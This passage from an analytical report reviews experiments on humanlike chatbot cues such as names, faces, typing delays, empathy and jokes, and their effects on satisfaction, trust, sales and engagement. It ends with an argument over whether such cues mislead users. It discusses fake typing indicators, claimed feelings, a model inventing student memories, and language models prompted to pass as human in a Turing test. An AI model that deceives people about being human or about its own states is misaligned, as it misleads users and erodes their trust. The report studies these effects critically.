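| The company, in the same experiment, after a warning not to expect much | 4.25 | 4.32 |

Customers who read the neutral stories didn't react this way. They were slightly more satisfied with Jamie (3.44) than with the plain chatbot (3.16), but the difference wasn't significant, and Jamie didn't significantly change their intention to buy.

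The evidence for the first two steps is fairly direct. In the experiment on buying intentions, participants expected more from Jamie (5.50 out of 7) than from the plain chatbot (4.94) before using them. Afterwards, they rated their actual performance about equally, at 3.88 for Jamie and 4.09 for the plain chatbot. Jamie fell short of expectations by 1.62 points and the plain chatbot by 0.85.

In another experiment, with 365 angry customers in the analysis, the chatbot sometimes answered the question and confirmed that the camera would arrive in time. When it did, ratings of the company no longer differed between the chatbots. This fits the mechanism, because a chatbot that does what people hoped for doesn't disappoint them. However, the test of whether the chatbot's effect depended on the outcome fell just short of significance (p = .07).

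This experiment also separated the face from the other cues by including a Jamie without one. When the problem stayed unresolved, the company's average rating fell from 5.06 with the plain chatbot to 4.69 with the faceless Jamie and 4.28 with the full version. Crolic and colleagues conclude that the effects of the cues probably add up, which here meant lower ratings. That fits the averages, but neither of the two smaller drops was significant by itself. The drops also don't match how humanlike the chatbots seemed. In a preliminary test, the name and wording raised humanlikeness from 2.38 to 4.14, while the face added only another 0.25 points. If only humanlikeness mattered, the name and wording should have caused most of the drop in ratings.

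The best evidence for the mechanism comes from changing expectations directly. Before the chat, some angry customers read that the chatbot would do its best but was "just a bot", and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. They then expected no more from Jamie than from the plain chatbot, and the difference in how they rated the company disappeared.

Even with the warning, the company scored 4.32 with Jamie, below the 4.63 it scored with the plain chatbot and no warning. The warning also reminded people that Jamie was a machine, so it may have worked partly by making Jamie seem less human. Telling people that Jamie was a bot without mentioning what it could do would help separate the effect of that reminder from the effect of describing Jamie's abilities.

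### How far the explanation goes

The third step, in which anger turns disappointment into punishment, has weaker support. When Crolic and colleagues tested the whole chain statistically, they estimated that expectations accounted for about 0.07 points of the 0.84-point difference in angry customers' buying intentions, with an interval that began barely above zero. They also found no significant difference between angry and neutral customers in how much expectations mattered. Something else about Jamie may have annoyed people. For example, a friendly assistant that says "I" and then can't help may seem like an employee reading from a script.

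It is also unclear how angry the customers were, but the amount of anger alone doesn't seem to explain who punishes a humanlike chatbot. In preliminary tests, people rated how angry and frustrated each story would make them. The "neutral" story in the satisfaction experiment scored 5.46 out of 7, the same as the "angry" story in the experiment on buying intentions, yet Jamie had a negative effect only with the "angry" story. This comparison is limited because the stories and outcomes differed and only about 25 people rated each story.

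In an otherwise identical experiment, sad customers were instead more satisfied with Jamie (2.53 out of 5) than with the plain chatbot (1.90). Crolic and colleagues had predicted that sadness wouldn't make people retaliate. But if Jamie raised sad customers' expectations too, they were also disappointed, and they still preferred Jamie. Sympathy or a sense of company may outweigh the disappointment for a sad customer.

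All of these customers were imagining their problems, but Crolic and colleagues also analysed real conversations from 2016 and 2017 between a European telephone company's customers and its chatbot. The chatbot had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman and a profile page with her likes and dislikes. Customers had rated 34,639 of the conversations. Among customers who used angry words, those who called the chatbot by name more often were less satisfied, but there was no such link among the other customers.

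This is weak evidence about design. Every customer saw the same chatbot, so the data can't show that its humanlike appearance lowered angry customers' satisfaction, although *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, the researchers' own summary, says it did. Customers' use of the chatbot's name may instead have been a sign of a bad conversation, since people sometimes use someone's name when they are losing patience. Only 7.5% of conversations had a rating, and some of the anger arose during the chat.

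Expectations didn't have this effect in every setting. The shoe shop chats that Lew and Walther tested fitted a shared script for conversation better, even though people expected more attentive replies from a human than from a chatbot. But their participants had no particular reason to be angry.

Crolic and colleagues advise companies to detect angry customers and give them a chatbot without humanlike cues. This seems reasonable for a chatbot that often fails, but it doesn't fix the failures. In their data, solving the customer's problem raised the company's average rating from 4.68 to 5.36, about as much as removing all the humanlike cues from a chatbot that didn't solve it.

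### The uncanny valley

The uncanny valley is a different possible drawback of humanlike design. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they are almost human and become unsettling. He thought liking would recover only when the resemblance was complete. A customer who has this reaction finds Jamie creepy, which is different from being disappointed that Jamie is useless. The two reactions may overlap, since some researchers think humanlike robots are unsettling because they don't act as their appearance leads people to expect.

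To find an uncanny valley in text, an experimenter would need to measure unease across chatbots with several degrees of humanlikeness. Unease would have to rise as the chatbots came close to human and fall again for the most humanlike ones. A comparison of only two chatbots, one plain and one humanlike, can't show both the rise and the fall.

None of the text experiments described so far meets this standard. *Help! Is My Chatbot Falling into the Uncanny Valley?* (2019) examined whether people feel uneasy when they aren't told whether they are talking to a chatbot or a human. It didn't compare degrees of humanlikeness, and it had only 28 participants. Kadambi and colleagues used three levels of warmth and found no significant drop in trust at the highest level, but trust isn't the opposite of unease. One of Zhou and Hu's participants found an agent somewhat "creepy", but this was the agent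 that edited its text on screen.

It is also hard to say what almost-human text would look like. An artificial face can have slightly wrong skin or eyes, but a language model can write a sentence that a person might have written. If such a sentence unsettles readers, it is probably because they know where it came from. "I missed you today" is ordinary from a friend but may be creepy from a bank's chatbot. So the uncanny valley remains unproven for text alone, and some of the unease people report may have little to do with the text seeming almost human.

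### Chatbots that fail less often

Most of this evidence comes from scripted or menu-based chatbots. Crolic and colleagues expected the harm to fade once AI could converse well enough, but they didn't expect this soon, citing a forecast that it wouldn't happen before 2029. Large language models have already closed much of the conversational gap.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 492 people took part in text exchanges designed to make strangers feel close quickly. They received replies from either human partners or a language model with minimal instructions. In emotionally engaging exchanges, the model's replies created more closeness than the humans' did, but only when the researchers labelled the model's replies as human.

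If nearly human text were unsettling in itself, the model should have done worse than the humans under the same label. The human label also raised no expectation that the model failed to meet. However, the researchers had prepared all the replies in advance, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a chatbot misunderstands someone or can't help them.

Current chatbots still fail in that sense. A chatbot may interpret a complaint correctly but not be authorized to issue a refund. It may also give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. Such failures might be rarer than those of a scripted chatbot but more surprising, because fluent wording can raise expectations even without a name or a face. If so, removing the name "Jamie" from a capable chatbot would do little to lower customers' expectations.

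Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the duality of GAI anthropomorphism and its joint effects*, ask whether a humanlike manner can compensate when generative AI fails at a task. They first interviewed 15 people about ChatGPT's successes and failures. The humanlike version in these interviews was a video of a digital person with a lifelike voice, and the plain version had a mechanical voice, so people's reactions may not carry over to text-only chatbots.

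Crolic and colleagues' experiments would be worth repeating with a current model. The experimenters could let the model grant some refunds but not others, vary its name and picture separately, and ask customers beforehand what they expected. If customers no longer expected more from a chatbot with a name and picture than from the plain version, the 2022 explanation would predict that the name and picture do no extra harm when a refund is refused.

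## Effects on trust, engagement and purchases

Companies usually give a chatbot a name or a warmer manner because they hope customers will, for example, buy a product, come back or follow advice. For this to work, the cue has to change customers' impression of the chatbot, and that impression has to change what they do. Many experiments show that cues can change impressions. There is less evidence that these impressions change behaviour, partly because any effect on behaviour is likely to be much smaller.

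Suppose a friendly manner makes a chatbot seem 0.4 standard deviations more humanlike, and people spend 0.3 standard deviations more for each standard deviation of humanlikeness. The effect of the manner on spending would then be:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations

An experimenter needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of social cues on how humanlike a chatbot seems, but about 2,200 to have the same chance of detecting their effect on spending. Most chatbot experiments have at most a few hundred participants, so they would probably miss the effect on spending. These numbers are based on the assumption that social cues affect spending only by making the chatbot seem more humanlike. A delayed reply could make it seem more humanlike but still lose a sale because the customer got tired of waiting.

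### A trust game in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured both impressions and behaviour in their second study. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects, and the researchers told them explicitly that it was a language model. The chatbot varied in two ways, each of them a cue bundle:

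| Bundle | Plain version | Humanlike version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji as its picture, quick and steady replies, neutral tone | Human emoji as its picture, a local name such as Alex, varying speed and length, slang and emojis |
| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Empathy, warmth, follow-up questions, a personality adapted to the user |

Each participant used a chatbot with one of the four combinations of humanlike design and sociability. On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot with both bundles 0.386 points more humanlike than the one with neither. Humanlike design alone raised the rating by 0.204 points and sociability alone by 0.181. These add up to 0.385, so the two bundles don't seem to have compensated for each other or clashed in their effect on this rating. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, competence and consciousness didn't change significantly.

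People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the plainest one. The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), so a typical user of the humanlike version sent more messages than about 60% of people who used the plain one.

This is limited evidence of engagement. The sociable chatbot asked follow-up questions, which people may answer without being more interested in the conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that the chatbot and its users both wrote more, so each may have prompted the other. And if the chats had the same limit of about five minutes as in the first study, we can't tell from the number of messages whether people would have stayed longer or come back the next day.

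The study measured trust with a game played for real money. Each participant received 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that number and could return any portion. A participant who sent 50 points kept 50, and the chatbot received 150. She finished with 125 points if it returned half and 50 if it returned nothing.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the plainest one (d = 0.002), and they did not report trusting it significantly more.

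A difference that isn't significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. To tell which, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used an equivalence test, with 0.20 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. They tested the hypotheses that humanlike cues raised trust by at least that much and that the cues lowered it by at least that much. They rejected both, so any effect on trust is probably smaller than 0.20 standard deviations in either direction.

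With about 600 people per version, the test can't rule out a rise or fall of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would hardly matter to one user, but it might matter to a company with a hundred million users.

The game may also have been a poor test of humanlike cues. Participants knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so they had good reason to keep the money however friendly it sounded. The game measured whether people relied on the chatbot's generosity, while the usual worry is that people will believe what a humanlike chatbot tells them. The questionnaire did cover whether participants thought the chatbot's information was correct, but people have little reason to care about that in a chat about food.

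Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the cues didn't make the chatbot seem more competent. This is plausible because competence had the largest effect on trust in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to medical or financial advice.

### Brazil and Japan

The effects may differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. In Brazil, humanlike cues made people more engaged, more willing to use the chatbot again and more inclined to see it as a friend. Brazilians also said they trusted it more. In Japan, people who used the version with humanlike design but a factual manner were less willing to use it again, less inclined to see it as a friend and less trusting of it.

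Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users quickly notice when a humanlike machine seems inauthentic because they are familiar with such machines. They compare this to the uncanny valley. But Japanese participants didn't find the humanlike versions significantly more humanlike, so it is hard to see how a chatbot that seemed almost human could have unsettled them. GPT-4o's slang and emojis may instead have seemed wrong in Japanese, since the researchers wrote its instructions in English, although experts had checked the versions for consistency across languages.

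The country results are exploratory, as the researchers say. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.40 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect on messages in the whole sample. The paper compares three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. If the cues had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be significant by chance. The researchers had written an analysis plan, but an upload problem kept them from formally registering it before they collected the data.

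The abstract overstates these results by reporting that humanlike design increased anthropomorphism in all the sampled countries. Within individual countries, the increase was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. Detecting effects of 0.20 would take about 400 people per version in each country, four times as many as the study had. Without a study of that size in Brazil and Japan, designers don't have enough evidence to assume that Brazilians like humanlike chatbots and Japanese people don't.

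### Selling clothes to a chatbot

*Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020) tested social cues on people selling used women's clothes to an American clothing retailer, a real transaction rather than an invented situation like a trust game. Customers described their clothes to a scripted chatbot on Facebook Messenger and received a cash offer. If they accepted, they gave their address, full name and phone number to get a shipping label. The researchers counted a sale as complete when the customer had the label.

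In late 2018, 323 people started a conversation. The chatbot randomly had any combination of three features:

- **Humour:** one of four jokes just before the offer, in place of a request to wait and a five-second pause.
- **Delay:** replies at a typing speed of 70 words a minute instead of instantly.
- **"Social presence":** a human name, informal wording, a typing indicator and read receipts. This was a cue bundle, although the researchers named it after the impression it was meant to create.

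About 2.6% of customers completed the sale when the chatbot had none of these features. One feature raised this by 6.7 percentage points, two by 5.0 and all three by 10.8, but only the last increase was clearly significant.

The increase in completed sales from under 3% to over 13% rests on very few people. Only 27 of the 323 customers completed a sale. Judging from the reported percentages, these included about one of the 43 people who used the plain chatbot and about six of the 44 who used the chatbot with all three features. Three more sales through the plain chatbot would have raised its rate to about 9% and made the difference much smaller.

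Schanke and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in 2019 with 546 customers. They compared the plain chatbot with one that added only the name, informal wording and typing signals. Together, these cues raised completed sales by about 5 percentage points (p = .046). This makes it more likely that humanlike cues help, although the result is barely significant and the experiment again did not separate the effects of the individual cues.

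The cues may have worked by making people more willing to share personal details. The chatbot asked for the size of the shipping box before it asked for an address, a name and a phone number. By the reported percentages, four people gave the plain chatbot the box size, but only one of them gave a phone number. Seven people gave the box size to the chatbot with all three features, and all of them gave a phone number. This fits the researchers' explanation, but a few customers changing their minds for other reasons could have produced the same pattern.

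### A better offer matters more

The researchers also varied the offer randomly around the retailer's usual $3.50 per item. When the chatbot had all three humanlike features, customers' decisions depended more on the size of the offer. Each extra dollar per item raised completed sales by 21 percentage points more than it did with the plain chatbot.

The benefit of the cues depends on the price offered. At the usual offer of $3.50, the three features raised completed sales by about 11 points. By the same estimates, the advantage would double at $4.00 and disappear at about $3.00. A retailer that makes its chatbot more humanlike and then lowers its offers might therefore gain nothing.

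Schanke and colleagues suggest that customers start to think about fairness, or to negotiate, when a chatbot seems more human. They cite experiments in which people rejected unfair offers from a human more often than the same offers from a computer. But they also cite one experiment that found the opposite, so the explanation is uncertain.

The result may be fragile. In a check that left out five customers, the reported estimate fell from 21 points to 3, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The smaller estimate isn't statistically significant, but the table marks it as significant and the text says that the estimates hardly changed, so the table may contain a mistake.

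An appendix to the later version of the paper, *Effects of 'Humanizing' Chatbots* (Schanke, 2020), estimates the effect of each feature separately:

| Feature | Change in completed sales (percentage points) | Extra change for each additional dollar per item (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | +6.7 | −0.2 |
| Name, informal wording and typing signals | +1.8 | +9.1 |
| Delay | −1.2 | +15.6 |

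Only humour's effect on completed sales and the delay's effect on price sensitivity were significant. If these estimates are right, the retailer should keep the jokes and drop the delay. The estimates also cast doubt on the fairness explanation, since people may be pickier after a delay simply because they expect the offer to be worth the wait.

A separate online test with 426 paid participants gave similar results. People liked the joking chatbot more than the plain one, and the slow chatbot less. But slow replies also reduced these participants' hourly earnings, a concern real customers wouldn't have.

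Schanke rightly calls the separate results far from conclusive. The experiment was too small to test how the three features worked together, and in the 2019 experiment the name, wording and typing signals had a larger effect than the 1.8 points in the table. The jokes also replaced a dull wait, so they might have less effect in a conversation with no wait.

### Three weeks with a walking coach

Humanlike cues can also make people use a chatbot less. *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change* (Cohen Rodrigues, de Buisonjé and colleagues, 2024) tested a scripted text coach that encouraged 121 young adults to walk more during three weeks in March and April 2020. The coach sent a short exercise every day, such as a quiz or a plan for reaching a step goal, and the researchers counted the days on which a participant replied to its last message before midnight.

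The coach had "visual" cues, "relational" cues, both or neither. The relational cues were empathy, humour, small talk and facts about the coach itself. The "visual" cues included a human picture and emoticons, but also a human tone and delayed replies, which this report classes as verbal and chronemic cues.

| Coach | Median days completed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| No human cues | 14 |
| Relational cues only | 16 |
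| Visual cues only | 7 |
| Both | 6 |

People whose coach had visual cues completed about half as many days as the others. Relational cues made no significant difference compared with no cues. By contrast, people in the trial by Sun and colleagues walked more with a chatbot that joked, but that chatbot also gave them fun facts about exercise.

Cohen Rodrigues and colleagues think the visual cues may have led people to expect a human coach, and the scripted replies then didn't meet that expectation. The researchers hadn't told participants whether the coach was a person or a program. Their explanation resembles what Crolic and colleagues found with angry customers, but Cohen Rodrigues's team didn't measure participants' expectations.

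The delayed replies could also explain the result, even if participants weren't disappointed. A day counted only if the participant finished the conversation, and each delay gave her another chance to put her phone down and forget to finish. She might have done the exercise and still been counted as missing the day. Testing a version with the picture and emoticons but instant replies would show whether the delay caused the result.

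The groups were small, with 24 to 37 people each. The visual-cues-only group had also walked less before the study, though not significantly. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the group with both kinds of cue had walked about as much as the others and still completed only six days.

The problem didn't show up in the questionnaire at the end of the study. Participants rated their "working alliance" with the coach, meaning how well they agreed on goals and tasks and how strong their bond was, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. But only 80 of the 121 participants responded, and people who had given up on the coach were probably less likely to respond.

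People who reported a better alliance had completed more days. The researchers conclude that a good alliance improves adherence, but adherence could equally improve the alliance, since people who keep talking to a coach have more chances to bond with it.

### Pooled results

*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 25 experiments with a total of 4,525 participants. Nearly all the agents were text-based. The experiments varied verbal cues such as empathy, small talk, jokes and references to what the user had said earlier, as well as a few emojis, but not names or pictures.

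The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, which is a difference in standard deviations with a correction for small samples:

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How people rated the agent | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as mood | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the agent | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

The effect on use wasn't statistically significant, and the effect on ratings was about four times as large. This roughly matches the prediction calculated at the start of this section. However, the two effects aren't directly comparable, because different studies measured each outcome and "use" included people's stated intentions as well as their behaviour. The figure for health outcomes comes from only three studies, and leaving one out changed it to 0.00 or 0.44, depending on which.

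Results also varied widely between studies, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Effects on ratings varied about six times as much as chance alone would produce, so a designer can't use the average of 0.45 to predict the effect of a particular cue. Qin and colleagues checked whether the participants' age, the health topic or the type of interaction explained the variation in ratings, and none did.

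The quality of the studies is another concern. Qin and colleagues judged that 11 of the 25 had a high risk of bias and only one had a low risk. They found no sign of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. But their statistical test used one result from each study, which left only 11 results on use, so few that the test could easily miss publication bias.

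Other meta-analyses are broader but less informative about text. Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang (2023) combined 82 samples from 42 articles in *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey*. They found that humanlike chatbots had a positive effect on customers' attitudes and behaviour overall and didn't increase negative attitudes. The effect depended on the outcome of the service, which fits the finding that a humanlike chatbot does most harm when it fails to solve an angry customer's problem.

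A 2021 meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues covered 108 samples with 11,053 people. According to *Talking body*, it included robots, chatbots and other AI and found a positive effect on trust. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a moderate positive effect on people's intention to use the agents. This effect came more from the agents seeming intelligent, useful and easy to use than from rapport. It also depended on the type of robot, so the average is a poor guide to what a name or an emoji does in a chat window.

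*Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) compared machines with human employees, rather than plain machines with humanlike ones. It used 1,191 results from 162 articles, and about 30% of the results concerned physical robots. Machines seemed much less humanlike than employees (r = −0.60), but only slightly reduced customers' intentions to do things like buy from the company (r = −0.13).

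Few changes to a chatbot could affect humanlikeness as much as replacing it with a person. If even that barely changes customers' intentions, adding a first name probably won't change them much. Miederer and colleagues also found that machines can seem warm and competent without seeming humanlike, and they suggest that managers may not need expensive humanlike design. But judging from their coding, about 70% of the results came from imagined scenarios, where participants had nothing to gain or lose.

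### Why surveys find more trust

Surveys tend to give more favourable results for humanlike chatbots than experiments do. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of correlations from 40 publications, found that people who see chatbots as more humanlike also trust them more. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found a similar link in a study of people who already used a virtual assistant. In the experiments the review covered, however, making a system more humanlike often had no effect on trust, or had one only under certain conditions.

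One likely reason, which also weakened Reani and colleagues' conclusion about trust, is that people who already like chatbots may rate them as both humanlike and trustworthy. These correlations therefore can't show that a new profile picture would make anyone trust a chatbot more.

Another reason may be that the experiments were too small. The studies of humanlike qualities in the systematic review had an average of 197 participants, about enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but not one of 0.12. Small experiments can also lead readers to overestimate an effect if only the significant results attract attention, because those results come mostly from samples in which chance made the effect look larger.

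Stated intentions have a different weakness, because people can easily say they would use a chatbot again without ever doing so. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of people said they would prefer an even more humanlike chatbot. Yet in the second study, people trusted the more humanlike versions no more than the less humanlike ones.

### Effects over time

Most of these experiments lasted only a few minutes, but people may use the same chatbot for years. Walther's theory predicts that the effects of cues will grow over that time, while Heyselaar's novelty explanation predicts that they will fade.

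Qin and colleagues found that the effect of verbal cues on use was smaller in more recent studies, by about 0.04 standard deviations a year. They suggest that the novelty has worn off or that users now expect more. The evidence for this is indirect because it compares different people and chatbots in different years, and doesn't follow the same people as they get used to a chatbot. Their search ended in 2023, so they included few studies of large language models.

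Researchers have started to follow users for longer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to three weeks of either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games, and checked four weeks later whether they had continued. Because word games lack Replika's name, its warmth and the conversation itself, this comparison can show the effects of talking to a companion but not which of its features cause them.

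*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) compared people's reactions to a plain text chatbot with their feelings about their own AI companions. They used the chatbot for four weeks because earlier work suggested this was the minimum for detecting nonlinear patterns, such as early enthusiasm that fades and later recovers. But people had chosen their own companions and already knew them, so a difference between the two chatbots could come from that choice and familiarity rather than from any social cue.

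The walking coach study is closer to what is needed because it varied the cues at random and recorded what people did for three weeks. However, Cohen Rodrigues and colleagues report only the total number of days each group completed. Daily figures would be more informative because they would show when the groups diverged. If the groups differed from the first day, people were probably reacting to the coach's appearance or slow replies. If the gap opened in the second week, they had more likely noticed over time how little the coach understood.

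## Whether humanlike cues mislead users

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike cues didn't raise trust, but a cue can mislead people without raising their trust. Suppose a customer tells a furniture shop's chatbot that her new wardrobe came without a door, and that she needs the door before her mother moves in on Saturday. The chatbot has its reply ready immediately but shows three moving dots for four seconds before sending it: "I feel awful about this! Your wardrobe is taking its open-door policy too far. A new door will arrive on Friday."

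The customer has seen a fake typing indicator, an expression of concern and a joke. The case against such cues runs roughly like this:

1. A humanlike cue conveys something about the sender, such as that somebody is typing.
2. When the sender is a chatbot, what the cue conveys is often false.
3. Users believe it or act on it.
4. This harms them.
5. **Thus:** humanlike cues often mislead users in harmful ways.

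The argument holds only if all four premises are true of the same cue. It would fail if nobody believed the false cues and the cues people did believe were true or harmless.

### What the cues convey

The best objection to the first premise is that many cues are mere conventions. People write "Dear" in letters to strangers. Similarly, the three dots of a typing indicator may now mean only that a reply is coming, and "I'm so sorry" may mean only that the sender has registered a problem.

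This is probably right about some users and some phrases. But if the typing dots conveyed only "please wait", a designer who wants the chatbot to seem human would have no reason to prefer them to a loading wheel. Some expressions of concern also convey more than others. "Sorry about the missing door" is close to a stock phrase, while "I feel awful" describes how the sender supposedly feels. A joke conveys less, mainly that the sender is being playful.

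The second premise faces a different objection, that these cues may convey something true, or nothing that could be false. The typing dots are accurate enough if the model is still composing its reply. A pun isn't a claim, and it works equally well whoever thought of it. The shop may regret the missing door, and if so, the chatbot is passing on that regret much as a receptionist would. Nobody has settled whether language models have anything like feelings, so critics can't assume that "I feel awful" is false.

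The objection holds for the joke, unless the chatbot jokes about its own shoes or its weekend in a way that users might take literally. It doesn't hold for the dots in the example, because the reply was already finished. The expression of concern is a less clear case. A shop with no evidence that its software feels awful shouldn't claim that it does, even if nobody can prove the claim false. It could instead write "That's a real nuisance with your mother arriving on Saturday", which describes the customer's situation rather than the chatbot's state.

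That sentence is also responsive, and the argument applies much less to responsiveness than to lifelikeness. The sentence conveys that the system used what the customer wrote, which is true. It would mislead her only if the chatbot hadn't used her message, for example if a script sent everyone the same sentence and happened to be right about her mother.

### Whether people can tell

One objection to the third premise is that users know they are talking to a machine and enjoy the cues as they would enjoy a play. The participant who comforted a chatbot after seeing its sad emojis knew that it couldn't feel emotions, so she acted on the cue without being misled. The phrase "or act on it" is therefore too broad. The argument works only if people do things they wouldn't do if they kept the truth in mind.

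Some users don't know they are talking to a chatbot. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) measured how often people mistake a model for a person when they aren't told which is which. A judge exchanged messages with a human and an AI simultaneously on a split screen, then decided which was the human. In the main experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers took turns as judge and as human witness in games of up to five minutes.

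All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Some also had a persona, which told them to reply like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human, so 50% means that they did no better than guessing:

| AI | Time limit | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 36% | 73% |
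| Llama 3.1 | 5 minutes | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 15 minutes | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 minutes | Not tested | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | Not tested |

The persona doubled the rate at which judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person, to nearly three times out of four. Both versions of the instructions told the model to pass as human, so the difference comes from how it tried to do so. The same rule set the models' reply delays with and without the persona, so slower typing can't be the whole explanation. But the persona combined several cues, and Jones and Bergen didn't test whether the slang, the shyness or something else made it work.

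The judges' reasons suggest that wording mattered a lot. Of the reasons they gave afterwards, 27% concerned linguistic style and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Some judges just said they could tell. The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing had imagined, in only 12%.

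One judge gave a typo as a reason for thinking they were talking to a person, but people in the bike-booking experiment blamed the chatbot's typing errors on its developer. Typos may therefore mislead people who are unsure what they are talking to, while those who know it is a chatbot may just see carelessness.

Judges also went by what they thought an AI wouldn't do. Some took ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, for a human because it seemed sarcastic or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. If people judge partly by their idea of AI, the cues that fool them will change as that idea changes. If a model became famous for using slang, for example, slang would no longer do much to make it seem human.

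These results are strong evidence that text alone can mislead people about whether they are talking to a human. The judges knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and were trying to identify it, so a customer who suspects nothing might be easier to fool. Frequent chatbot use and knowledge of language models didn't predict accuracy, which makes it doubtful that people will simply learn to protect themselves. However, the results are of little use for estimating how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. The models usually lost unless they were told to win the game by passing as a shy student, and shops don't usually give their chatbots such instructions.

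People who know they are using AI can still form narrower false beliefs about it. Tan and colleagues' participants found replies more thoughtful after a longer, artificial delay, and Crolic and colleagues' customers expected more from the humanlike "Jamie" than from an equally capable plain chatbot. There is weaker evidence that cues make people believe a chatbot has an inner life, since participants in the six-country study didn't find the more humanlike versions significantly more conscious. The third premise therefore seems right about effort and ability but doubtful about feelings, at least for short conversations.

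### What happens when people see a label

AI disclosure means telling users that they are talking to a machine. If humanlike cues work partly by misleading people about this, disclosure should weaken the cues' effect. Two experiments from 2026 seem to have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

In the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, German students answered eight questions and read their partner's answer to each. Some students got small-talk questions, while others got more personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was. Human partners had written some of the answers in a laboratory. The rest came from PaLM 2, an older Google model, which had generated six fictional students and their answers. Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped more in each successive picture.

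The table gives the average closeness after the personal questions, from 1 to 9. The figures in the bottom row are worked out from the averages that the paper reports for each label and each kind of partner:

| What participants believed | Human-written answers | AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Partner is an AI | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |

The AI's advantage was 0.63 points under the human label and nearly zero under the AI label. The paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which matches these averages. But the test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label wasn't significant (p = .155), so "only" overstates the evidence. The overall effect of the label is better supported. Across both kinds of answer, closeness averaged 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label (p = .028).

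Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did well because it disclosed more about itself. Its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers had more of these words. This matters for the second premise because the AI described memories of students who didn't exist. Participants who were told the AI was human felt closer to it because of a made-up life, which is a clearer case of a false cue working than any typing indicator.

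The other experiment found no such effect of the label. Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, showed 307 people a potential partner's dating profile with ten answers to personal questions. A language model had written all the answers, but the label was either "human" or "AI". The label had no significant effect on how close people felt to the partner or on their intimate interest in the partner. Both depended instead on how good and how humanlike people found the answers.

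One possible explanation is that the students took part in an exchange, while the dating participants only read and rated. Students who thought their partner was an AI wrote less, averaging 182 words instead of 198, and people who wrote less felt less close. If a label works mainly by making people contribute less to a conversation, it should have little effect on people who don't write anything. This is plausible, but the link between length and closeness is a correlation, and students who felt distant from the start might have written less for that reason.

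The two results may also be compatible. The label's effect among the students was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an experiment with 307 people in two equal groups would fail to detect an effect of that size about 40% of the time. The settings differed too. The students were making a friend of their own gender, and the researchers left out six people who doubted that the exchange was live. Someone reading a dating profile may have judged from the text whether a human wrote it and paid little attention to the label.

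Researchers could test this by giving the same AI-written answers to people who reply to them and people who only read them, using both labels in each group. If the explanation about effort is right, the label should matter much more to the people who reply.

Disclosure reduced closeness among the students but didn't prevent it. Those who thought they were dealing with an AI still felt about one point closer at the end than at the start. Defenders of humanlike cues can fairly say that much of the cues' effect remains when users know they are talking to an AI, though critics can answer that those users may still be responding to an invented life story.

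### Whether it harms anyone

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend in general. A customer who falsely believes that a chatbot spent four seconds typing loses four seconds. If the wait is unavoidable, the dots may even help her, as they did during the long waits in the hotel videos. An unfunny joke annoys her without deceiving her. If an expression of concern makes her feel better, that improvement is real, whatever produced the sentence.

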